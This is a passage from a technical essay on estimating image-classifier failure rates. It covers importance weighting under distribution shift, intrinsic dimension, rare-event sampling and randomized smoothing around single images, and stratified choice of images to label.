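and the average of its square is exp(δ²). A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives exp(0.01), so the test needs only 1% more images. With d independent numbers, each shifted by the same amount, the weights multiply and so do the averages:

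growth in sample size = exp(δ²) × exp(δ²) × … = exp(d · δ²) = exp(0.01 · d)

| Numbers per input | Growth in sample size |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.08 times |
| 784 | about 2,500 times |
| 3,072 | about 2 × 10^13 times |
| 196,608 | about 10^854 times |

When each image consists of 784 numbers, 10,000 test images provide about as much information as four images drawn from actual use, because nearly all the weight falls on the few test images that happen to look like those from use.

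The calculation assumes that the weights are known exactly, but in practice the tester has to estimate them, which adds further error. The tester can avoid estimating two separate densities by training a second classifier to tell test images from images in use and calculating the weights from its outputs, but the penalty shown in the table would remain even with perfect weights.

The other assumptions are that every number follows a normal distribution with the same spread in test and use, that all of them shift equally, that failures are unrelated to the weights, and that the numbers are independent. Pixels violate the last assumption, since neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together. Correlation can make the required sample much smaller or much larger. Suppose any two of the 784 pixels have a correlation of 0.5. If every pixel is brighter in use by a tenth of a standard deviation,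 the required sample grows by only 2%, because the test images already vary a lot in overall brightness. If half the pixels are brighter by that amount and the other half darker, it grows by a factor of about 6.5 million, because the test images seldom vary in that way. A new camera with a slightly different sensor pattern could therefore increase the required sample more than a cloudy day would.

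The number of extra samples needed depends on how much the two distributions differ overall. A single number shifted by 2.8 standard deviations requires as many as 784 independent numbers each shifted by 0.1. Adding dimensions increases the number of samples needed when each added number brings its own small difference. If the test data and the data in use have the same distribution, all the weights are 1 and no extra samples are needed, even for inputs of 196,608 numbers.

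Compressing the images into codes reduces the number of test images needed, but weights calculated from the codes can correct only for differences that the codes record. Suppose the vehicle's network fails on 1% of clear images and 11% of images with silt in the water. Silt appears in 10% of the test images but in half of the images the vehicle takes in use, so the test measures a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 6%. If the codes record the objects but not the silt, and the objects are equally common in both sets of images, every weight will be 1. The weighted estimate will still be 2%, and the effective sample size won't reveal the error because it will equal the full number of test images.

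### How many dimensions images really have

An image made of random pixel values almost never looks like a photograph. Many researchers conclude that real images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. They call the surface's number of dimensions the intrinsic dimension. If it is small, density estimation can be much easier than the pixel count suggests.

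Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between images. On a line, doubling the distance from a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a sheet it multiplies the number by four, and in m dimensions by 2^m. For an image with nearest neighbours at distances T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₖ, the local estimate is

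m = 1 / [ 1/(k − 1) · Σ ln(Tₖ / Tⱼ) ], summed over j from 1 to k − 1

Depending on the number of neighbours used, the method gave 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images each consisted of 150,528 numbers. To check the method, Pope and colleagues generated pictures of dogs with a network while varying only ten of its input numbers, and the estimates were close to ten.

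They also tested whether intrinsic dimension or image size matters for learning. Networks trained to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated pictures needed more examples to reach the same test error when the pictures had a higher intrinsic dimension. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across, with the number of varying inputs held fixed, had little or no effect. The experiment did not directly measure how many examples it takes to estimate a trained network's failure rate, but it does support the idea that pixel count is the wrong measure of difficulty even for tasks in which dimension matters.

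Later work suggests that the estimates are too low. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. They added faint noise to an image many times and recorded the direction in which the model moved each copy to remove the noise. These directions point back towards the surface of real images. The number of independent directions is the number of dimensions perpendicular to the surface, and subtracting it from the total number of dimensions gives the dimension of the surface.

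Stanczuk and colleagues used a diffusion method to estimate the dimension of MNIST images. Their highest estimate for each digit ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, whereas the method of Pope and colleagues gave 13 or 14 for MNIST. On artificial images with exactly 100 dimensions, the diffusion method gave 98 and 100, while the nearest-neighbour method gave between 34 and 40. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained autoencoders with codes of different lengths. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply with codes of around 14 numbers and levelled off only near 152. The eight-number codes that Dong and colleagues used for MNIST therefore probably discard a good deal of information.

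Other comparisons show the same weakness in the nearest-neighbour method. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), the method gave an estimate of 35.7 dimensions for a 70-dimensional shape, while three of the ten methods tested came within one dimension of the true value. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) places the method in the bottom tier and reports a fairly large bias even for simple shapes with 2,000 points.

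Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension of photographs, so the higher estimates are also uncertain. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, developed a faster diffusion-based method and found that its estimates for natural images changed with the network's design, though they still consider it useful for ranking images by complexity. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, called it "highly unrealistic" to assume flat surfaces, as Kamkari and colleagues had done in proving their method correct. According to *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026), the statistical theory of such methods is still developing, and the trained models can add further errors.

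The disagreement matters a great deal for density estimation. Even if a method could take full advantage of the images having fewer dimensions than pixels, halving its error would take about 360 times as many images in 13 dimensions and 3 × 10^23 times as many in 152. Both increases are far below the 10^118 for 784 pixels, but only the one for 13 dimensions is practical for a tester.

A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't guarantee that weighting will work. It describes the collected images, and images from use may lie on a different surface. If the two surfaces don't overlap, the test contains no images like those from use, and no weights can make up for the missing images. Noise can cause this mismatch. Pope and colleagues added random noise with a chosen number of dimensions to real images, which gave the collection at least that many dimensions. Silt or a grainy sensor could have a similar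 effect on the vehicle's images.

### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

In Wiesbrock's method, which uses no pixel densities, the tester lists the attributes a scene can have, divides each into classes, and assigns a probability to each class. For a railway, the attributes include the weather, the type of line, the curves in the track and the signals beside it. Some attributes depend on each other, so the tester also specifies, for example, that high-speed lines tend to have longer and straighter sections. An algorithm then works out the probabilities of the combinations.

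To create a test, the tester draws a combination according to its probability and then chooses exact values for its details. For example, if the combination includes a fast vehicle and "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h, the computer might pick 87 km/h. A simulator can then render the scene as an image. A model of the underwater vehicle's surroundings might list the object, its distance, the light and the amount of silt. Six objects, four distances, three levels of light and three levels of silt give 216 combinations, whatever the camera's resolution.

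The same model can correct an existing test. The tester labels each old test image with its attributes, compares how common each combination is in the test and in use, and weights the results accordingly. In the silt example, clear images receive a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and silted ones a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The corrected failure rate is

0.9 × 0.56 × 1% + 0.1 × 5 × 11% = 6%

which is the true rate. Wiesbrock notes that the tester must then recalculate the statistical significance, and that the test must include every combination that occurs in use with more than a negligible probability.

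Even with attributes, the required sample can become very large if the mismatch involves many of them. Using 900 cats and 100 dogs increases the required sample by a factor of about 2.2. If ten independent attributes were each as far from their true proportions, the factor would be 2.2^10, or about 2,650, slightly more than for the 784 shifted pixels. Drawing new test scenes from the model avoids this increase because the scenes don't need weights.

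The larger gap is that an attribute model ignores differences between images in the same class, such as all images of an oil barrel at medium distance in silted water. Differences in failure rate within a class cause no bias if the tester draws its images as they occur in use. With old or rendered images, the proportions within the class may be wrong, and the correction is then reliable only if the failure rate is the same throughout the class or the differences happen to cancel out. Wiesbrock therefore recommends dividing the classes until the failure rate within each is likely to be uniform, but concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. A rendered barrel may also be easier to recognise than a real one with weeds growing on it, and weighting by attributes will not reveal this.

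The probabilities also need evidence. Wiesbrock takes some from published statistics and suggests checking the model against data. In the railway example, however, many attributes have equal probabilities, and the model ignores dependencies such as cars slowing near a crossing. The AI-LOK research project has used a rudimentary model of this kind to prepare tests for a railway object detector. Wiesbrock leaves a detailed trial on a concrete AI system, with a comparison against conventional methods, for future work.

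### When the profile changes after deployment

Even a perfect profile can go out of date. If silt becomes more common and appears in 80% of the vehicle's images, the failure rate rises from 6% to

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 11% = 9%

without any change to the network. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the estimated profile from the images that arrive during operation and adding a detector for sudden changes. None of these images needs a label, so the vehicle could in principle do this continuously.

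An updated profile shows how often each kind of image occurs, but the failure rates still come from the old test. The figure of 9% is correct only if the network still fails on 11% of silted images. If the silt has also become thicker, the true rate may be higher, and someone has to label new images to find out. These need no weights if they are a random sample of the images the vehicle now records.

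## Rare errors around a single image

When labels are scarce, a tester can get many tests from one labelled image by altering it slightly and running the classifier on each altered copy. For example, the tester might start with a handwritten 7 that the classifier labels correctly and make each pixel lighter or darker by at most ε, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call the set of all images that can be made this way a ball of radius ε, although it is shaped like a cube because distance here means the largest change to any pixel.

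The tester may want to know how often the classifier misclassifies an image drawn at random from the ball. This is an ordinary failure rate, and the zero-failure test works as before, with images drawn from the ball in place of new images. Or the tester may want to know whether the ball contains any image that the classifier misclassifies. The ball has no errors if every image in it receives the correct label, a condition that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) states formally.

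### A failure region that sampling never finds

Suppose the classifier misreads every image in a smaller ball that lies inside the large one and has half its radius. In two dimensions the smaller ball would fill a quarter of the large one, in three dimensions an eighth, and in d dimensions

(1/2)^d

For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this is 2^−784, or about 10^−236. A zero-failure test would need about 3 × 10^236 random copies to rule out a region of this size, so random sampling will never find it. But the region adds only 10^−236 to the failure rate under random changes, so it matters only if somebody searches for it.

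In high dimensions, slightly shrinking a ball removes almost all of its volume. Reducing the radius to 98.25% of the original can leave only about a millionth of the volume.

Failure regions can also have shapes other than small balls. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images read as 7 from those read as 1, and the shortest change that crosses it has length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Random noise of total length L, spread over d pixels, typically moves the image only L/√d towards or away from the boundary, because most of the noise points in other directions. With 784 pixels, √d is 28, so noise of length 5 typically moves the image 5/28, or 0.18. The boundary is then 5.6 standard deviations away, and normally distributed noise crosses it about once in 100 million tries, even though the noise is five times as long as the shortest harmful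 change. In an image of two pixels, noise of the same length would cross the boundary 39% of the time.

*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that the same ratio of 1/√d holds for neural networks. More pixels can therefore make errors near an image rarer, which increases the sample size needed. For a given error rate, the sample size for simple random sampling still doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

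A network's training also affects how often random changes cause errors. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) compared two networks for CIFAR10 under changes of up to 0.157 per pixel. For many images, the network trained on random noise misread some altered versions but not others. For the adversarially trained network, nearly every image had an error rate close to 0 or 1.

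### Reaching a rare error in stages

Simple random sampling treats all correct answers alike, including those that were nearly wrong. Rare-event sampling uses these near misses to guide further sampling towards the errors. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) does this with adaptive multilevel splitting, a method that grew out of work on particle transmission in 1951.

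They first need a score for how close an image is to causing an error. A classifier computes a number for each label and returns the label with the highest number, so they use

s(x) = highest number for any wrong label − number for the correct label

The score is negative when the classifier reads the image correctly, and it rises to zero as the image approaches an error. With 10,000 samples per level, the method then works as follows:

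1. Draw 10,000 random images from the ball and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold that the highest-scoring tenth of them reach. Keep those 1,000 images and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 images again.
4. Change each copy slightly, many times over, rejecting any change that takes it out of the ball or below the threshold. This spreads the copies over the part of the ball above the threshold.
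5. Set a higher threshold in the same way and repeat until the threshold reaches zero, where the errors begin.

If the thresholds are L₁, L₂ and so on, the error rate is the product

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ the previous threshold)

Each factor except perhaps the last is about one tenth, and 10,000 samples are enough to estimate a probability of one tenth well.

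Consider an error with a probability of 10^−12. Simple random sampling needs a million million copies to find one such error on average, and 10^14 to measure its rate with a relative error of 10%. Splitting reaches it in twelve levels, since 0.1^12 = 10^−12, and uses 12 × 10,000 = 120,000 samples. If the samples at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be

12 × (1 − 0.1) / (10,000 × 0.1) = 0.0108

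which is a relative error of about 10%, the same as for the 10^14 simple samples.

The figure of 120,000 leaves out most of the classifier runs, because the classifier has to run again after every small change in step 4. With 1,000 changes per copy, eleven rounds of copying take 110 million runs, which is still about 900,000 times fewer than 10^14. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that splitting generally needs about N × |log₁₀ P| samples for an event with probability P, where N is the number of samples per level. An error ten times rarer therefore needs only one more level.

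If the ball contains no errors, the threshold never reaches zero and the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero. In one experiment, they set the minimum at e^−250, or about 10^−109. The rate for the half-radius ball, 10^−236, is far below this minimum, so the method would report a rate of zero. A lower minimum would let the search continue, but it would reach the region only if the scores rose along the way. Otherwise, the surviving copies may gather elsewhere.

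### How well splitting works

Webb and colleagues first tried the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties of this network, and exact methods had shown that 172 of them could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and reported zero for the other 328. Simple sampling with 10 billion samples missed the eight rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took about three seconds.

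They then estimated error rates around ten test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR10. Splitting agreed closely with simple sampling where errors were common enough for 5 billion simple samples to measure. Each estimate took about twenty minutes with simple sampling and a few minutes with splitting. On a CIFAR100 network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with simple sampling, which took an hour.

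Images with more pixel values did need more computation. On MNIST, 250 small changes per copy gave acceptable accuracy, but CIFAR10 images, which have about four times as many pixel values, needed more changes to reach comparable accuracy. The general reason, given in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026), is that chains of small random changes can be slow to spread out in high dimensions.

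Too few changes per copy make the estimated error rate too low. Tit and colleagues showed this on MNIST with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel. With few changes per copy, Webb's method gave error rates far below the reference value, and it needed at least 500 changes per copy to reach that value. Tit and colleagues replaced the blind changes with ones that follow the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and needed only 10. On ResNet18, an ImageNet network, Webb's method wrongly reported an error rate of zero even at large settings, while the gradient-based methods found errors.

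A splitting estimate also doesn't automatically come with a confidence bound. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test of whether the error rate lies below a critical level, with guarantees that hold for finite samples. Wang and colleagues instead prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true rate. This protects against a large overestimate but doesn't exclude an underestimate, which would worry a safety assessor more.

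Wang and colleagues also replace the hand-made score with one that a network learns from examples of errors. On 100 MNIST images, a million simple samples per image gave an average error rate of 0.403% under random changes. Their method gave 0.402% to 0.403%, while a traditional form of splitting gave 0.96%. These errors were common enough to check by simple sampling, which also supplied the data for the experiment. For error rates of 10^−12, the method would need another source of examples.

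### Sampling where the errors are

In importance sampling, a more direct method, the tester draws copies from a distribution in which errors are common and multiplies each result by an importance weight, as in the correction for cats and dogs.

When the flat boundary is 5.6 standard deviations away, the tester can centre the noise on the nearest point of the boundary instead of on the original image. About half of the copies then cause errors, and the weights correct for this shift to give an estimate of 1 in 100 million. A relative error of 10% requires about 640 copies, compared with 9 billion for simple sampling. The 640 figure is the same for 784 pixels as for 150,528 because only the direction across the boundary matters.

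A real network's boundary has many pieces, and the tester has to find every piece that contributes much to the error rate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tried this around an MNIST image with a small network that had two layers of 20 neurons each. Even for this network, the sampling distribution had to cover a huge number of points. Missing some of them usually makes the estimate too low. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, used adversarial attacks to find the points. They got accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR10 but say that the method can't handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet.

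Newer methods address other weaknesses. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) uses the shape of the failure region near its most important point to choose where to sample. A sampling distribution that is too narrow can produce a few enormous weights and an estimate with infinite variance. To address this, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, build the distribution from several bell curves and keep the variance of each above half that of the original noise.

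One of their tests used 62 random numbers to disturb the parameters of a ResNet18 network, and the event they were estimating had a probability of 6 in 100,000. With 100,000 samples, their estimates came within about 5% of a reference based on 50 million simple samples, whereas 100,000 simple samples would contain about six such events. But an image has far more than 62 numbers. Each bell curve also needs a value for every pair of dimensions, or about 308,000 values for an MNIST image and 11 billion for an ImageNet photograph.

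### Ruling out every error

Unlike these methods, exact verification can prove that a ball contains no errors, and it does so without sampling. The verifier calculates bounds on the network's output scores that hold for the entire ball. If the lower bound for the correct label is above the upper bound for every other label, the ball contains no errors. If the bounds are too loose for the verifier to tell whether there is an error, it splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates bounds for each.

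Verification is difficult because there are so many cases to check. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. In the competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines limits on the outputs with case splitting. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports considerable progress but says that hard cases often remain infeasible within a reasonable computing budget.

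Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of network size by changing the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) run the original classifier on many copies of the image, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and return the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, not to the original classifier.

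Suppose the original classifier answers "7" on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. If somebody alters the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the path of the move. The distance from the image to that boundary is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. Until the image has moved that far, more than half of the cloud is still on the right side, so the majority vote is still "7".

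Smoothing lets a finite sample rule out every harmful change within R because the result no longer depends on whether any error exists, but on how often errors occur, which sampling can estimate. A failure region that fills 10^−236 of the space can fool the original classifier, but it's far too small to change a majority vote.

The tester doesn't know p exactly and uses a lower confidence bound instead. Cohen and colleagues take 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to calculate the bound, at 99.9% confidence. If all n copies give the same answer, the bound comes from the zero-failure formula:

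p ≥ 0.001^(1/n)

For 100,000 copies this gives p ≥ 0.999931 and a certified radius of 3.8σ.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 10,000,000 | 4.8σ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5.7σ |

A hundred times more copies add only about one standard deviation. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, so 10 million would take about three hours.

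More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results on 500 ImageNet photographs, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Best σ | Correct and certified | Correct without a certificate requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

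A radius of 1 allows a single pixel value to change by the full brightness range, or 1,000 values to change by about 8 steps out of 255 each.

### Where the number of pixels returns

The formula for the certified radius doesn't include the number of pixels, but the radius measures the total length of a change. Changing each of d values by 0.01 gives a length of 0.01 · √d, so the radius needed to cover every change of up to 0.01 per value grows with the size of the image. With σ fixed at 0.25 and no errors among the noisy copies, the tester needs the following numbers of copies.

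| Values per image | Required radius | Noisy copies, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.28 | 50 |
| 3,072 | 0.55 | about 520 |
| 150,528 | 3.88 | about 5 × 10^54 |

This frequentist bound does need an impossibly large sample because the input has many dimensions and the guarantee must hold for every combination of small changes.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a person can still recognise a large picture at a noise level that would make a small one unrecognisable. If σ could grow in proportion to √d, the required number of copies would stay the same. But covering a radius of 3.88 with 100,000 copies would require a σ slightly above 1, and at that noise level the ImageNet classifier was right only 44% of the time.

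Other kinds of noise don't remove the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers a large class of distributions in which the noise in each pixel is independent. It proves that, for limits on the change per pixel, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which is a factor of about 14 from MNIST to ImageNet.

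*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) presents a limit on the total length of a change that also contains 1/√d. But the limit includes the typical length of the noise, which grows as √d when σ is fixed. These two factors nearly cancel, so the limit is roughly 5σ for large images of any size, close to the 4.8σ that 10 million copies can certify.

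Certification by smoothing still takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, according to *LipNeXt* (2026). The paper reports that existing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but describes even this as too high for security-critical uses. It instead builds networks whose outputs can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input, which gives a certificate without sampling. The method scales to networks with a billion parameters.

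### Why the copies are cheap, and what they leave out

A tester can use 100,000 randomly altered copies of an image because each copy keeps the original's label, so the test requires only computation. Small random changes rarely alter the correct answer, unlike the deliberate changes that Tramèr and colleagues searched for.

All the copies the tester makes come from one image, however many there are. Suppose the classifier has an error rate of 10^−12 around most images, but one image in a thousand is fragile, and the classifier misreads half of its altered versions. The average error rate is then about 5 in 10,000, and measuring the 10^−12 more precisely makes no difference to it. Tit and colleagues observe that simple sampling works for the average over many images because a few fragile images dominate it. The tester needs new images from actual use to learn how common fragile images are.

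The error rate also depends on the kind of noise. Most of the image experiments described here change every pixel independently, while a shadow or a dirty lens changes many pixels together. If a shadow falls on the picture once in 1,000 times and causes an error half of those times, the error rate is 5 in 10,000, even if independent noise causes an error only once in 10^12 tries. Tit and colleagues mention a more realistic source of random noise, the camera sensor, which becomes noisier when the camera raises its sensitivity at night.

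*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. These changes are more realistic, but the benchmark weights the five levels equally, while in actual use the mildest might affect a camera's images every day and the worst only once a year. The tester would need to know how often each corruption occurs to turn the results into a failure rate.

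A generative model could supply realistic changes together with their probabilities. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) steers a diffusion model towards rare events and uses weights to recover their probability. They tested this on a climate model, estimating the chance of extreme heat and drought in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. For events with probabilities from 10^−3 to 10^−5, the method was between 9 and 1,413 times faster than simple sampling. The probabilities are only as accurate as the generative model, whose training data may include few extreme cases. Newly generated photographs would also need labelling, because they have no original from which to inherit a label.

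## Choosing which images to label

New images are often easy to collect during use, but somebody has to label them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, give the example of a hospital that wants to check a tumour classifier on its own patients. The hospital can gather plenty of scans, but it may need a biopsy to find out whether a scan shows a malignant tumour.

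The tester has a large pool of unlabelled images but can label only a few hundred. If the classifier errs on 1% of them, a random sample of 200 will contain only about two errors. Most classifiers report a confidence score with each answer, and low scores tend to go with mistakes. The tester would like to label more of the low-scoring images, but the error rate in that sample would then overstate the classifier's overall error rate.

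### Counting an error more than once

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 images, and the classifier has low confidence on 50 of them. The tester labels 25 of these 50, chosen at random, and 50 of the other 950. Each labelled image from the first group stands for two images in the pool, and each from the second group stands for 19. If the tester finds five errors in the first group and one in the second, the estimated failure rate is

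(5 × 2 + 1 × 19) / 1,000 = 2.9%

although 6 of the 75 labelled images, or 8%, were errors. In general,

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ Iᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the labelled images

where N is the size of the pool, Iᵢ is 1 if the classifier gets image i wrong, and πᵢ is the probability that the tester labels image i. An image that the classifier gets wrong adds 1/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds exactly 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true failure rate of the pool. This holds even if the confidence scores are worthless, and it involves no prior belief. It does require that every image has some chance of getting a label and that the tester knows this chance.

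These are importance weights, as in the underwater example, but here the tester sets the probabilities rather than estimating them. Reconstructing the probabilities afterwards is much less reliable. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) found that targeted selection badly distorted the measured accuracy of sound classifiers. When selection targeted the recordings the classifier was least sure of, one of the three corrections tried had no effect.

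### Dividing the labels between easy and hard images

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the pool into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Let W be a group's share of the pool, λ_g its failure rate, and n_g the number of labels it receives. The overall estimate is the average of the groups' measured failure rates, weighted by W, and its variance is

Σ W² · λ_g(1 − λ_g) / n_g, summed over the groups

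For a fixed total of n labels, the variance is smallest when n_g is proportional to W · √(λ_g(1 − λ_g)). *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses this rule, which is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The variance is then

(Σ W · √(λ_g(1 − λ_g)))² / n

Take a pool in which 95% of the images fail at a rate of 0.1% and the other 5% at a rate of 20%. The overall failure rate is 1.095%, and simple random sampling has a variance of 0.01095 × 0.98905 / n = 0.01083/n. With the best allocation, the variance is

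(0.95 × 0.0316 + 0.05 × 0.4)² / n = 0.0025/n

which is about 4.3 times smaller, so the tester needs about 4.3 times fewer labels.

| How the tester divides the labels | Share of labels for the hard 5% | Labels for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 5%, varying by chance | about 9,030 |
| In proportion to group size | exactly 5% | about 7,460 |
| Best allocation | 40% | about 2,090 |

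Most of the saving comes from labelling hard images at eight times their share of the pool. But the tester has to guess the failure rates beforehand. If the two groups fail equally often, the 60:40 split needs about 1.5 times as many labels as random sampling. Allocating labels in proportion to group size needs no more than random sampling in that case, but it saves only 17% when the guessed rates are right.

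### When confidence is misplaced

Li and colleagues ranked the images by the network's confidence and put the top 80% in one group, the next 10% in a second and the last 10% in a third. They gave a fifth of the labels to the first group and two fifths to each of the others. They tested this on MNIST with three networks of the LeNet family, using 35 to 180 labels and repeating each test 50 times. The variance of the accuracy estimate was 38%, 37% and 20% of the variance under random sampling. The 20% was for the most accurate network, which classified 98.7% of the digits correctly and needed only a fifth as many labels as random sampling to reach the same variance.

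They then trained networks on corrupted data, for example by swapping the labels of all the eights and zeros. These networks got about a fifth of the test digits wrong, and presumably gave most of their wrong answers with confidence. The same division of labels now had 2.9 to 3.8 times the variance of random sampling. This is about what the variance formula predicts if errors are equally common in all three groups:

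0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

A tester who checks a classifier because it may be unreliable in a new setting has little reason to trust its confidence there.

Li and colleagues therefore preferred a method that does not use confidence. It searches for a small sample in which the outputs of the neurons in the network's last hidden layer, the step before the answer, are distributed as in the whole pool. The method divides each neuron's range into 20 parts, so even 50 neurons would give 20^50, or about 10^65, combinations. To avoid this, it matches each neuron's distribution separately. In 16 experiments on MNIST, ImageNet and a collection of road images for predicting steering angles, the variance was between 38% and 71% of the variance of random sampling, with the smallest reduction for the network with 98.7% accuracy.

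The final estimate is an unweighted average. Li and colleagues call it unbiased, but this requires the sample to match the pool exactly. An algorithm that searches for a typical sample is unlikely to give every image the same chance of selection. In a later comparison on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the method's estimates began to drift away from the true accuracy as the sample grew from 200 to 800 images, whereas an unbiased estimate should get closer to it.

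### Looking for errors on purpose

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo made that comparison in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021). They wanted to find as many errors as possible while still estimating accuracy. Their method, DeepEST, labels one image at a time. Four times out of five it favours suspicious images, and otherwise it picks one at random. An image counts as suspicious if the network's confidence is low or its internal response to the image is far from its responses to the training images. One version combines both signals.

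They tested five networks with 200 labels each and repeated every test 30 times. The last two columns of the table show the mean squared error of the accuracy estimate, scaled so that random sampling has an error of 1.

| Network and images | True accuracy | Errors found at random | Errors found using confidence | Squared error, confidence | Squared error, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
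| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.05% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.68% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR10 | 80.66% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 93.59% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR100 | 70.48% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The method is very good at finding errors. With confidence alone, it found nearly half the errors the two MNIST networks make on 10,000 images, but its accuracy estimates were worse than those from random sampling on all five networks. The combined signal gave much better estimates on three networks and worse ones on the other two, and it found fewer errors.

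Large weights can cause this. An image that looks safe can enter the sample only through the one draw in five that is random. If LeNet5 misclassifies it, the error counts five times as much as it would in a random sample. In a test of 200 images, one such error raises the estimated failure rate by 2.5 percentage points, nearly twice LeNet5's true failure rate. If no such error turns up, the estimate is too low. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes both problems for language models, where a few failures can carry most of the weight and a sample of practical size can miss some kinds of failure.

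Choosing more of the images at random limits how much a single error can affect the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which looks for rare failures of language models, mixes in random samples to keep the weights bounded. If half the labels go to random images, no error can count more than twice as much as in a random sample, and for rare errors the variance is at most roughly double. In simulations for *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), labelling by uncertainty often worked best when a substantial share of the choices were random.

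### Later comparisons

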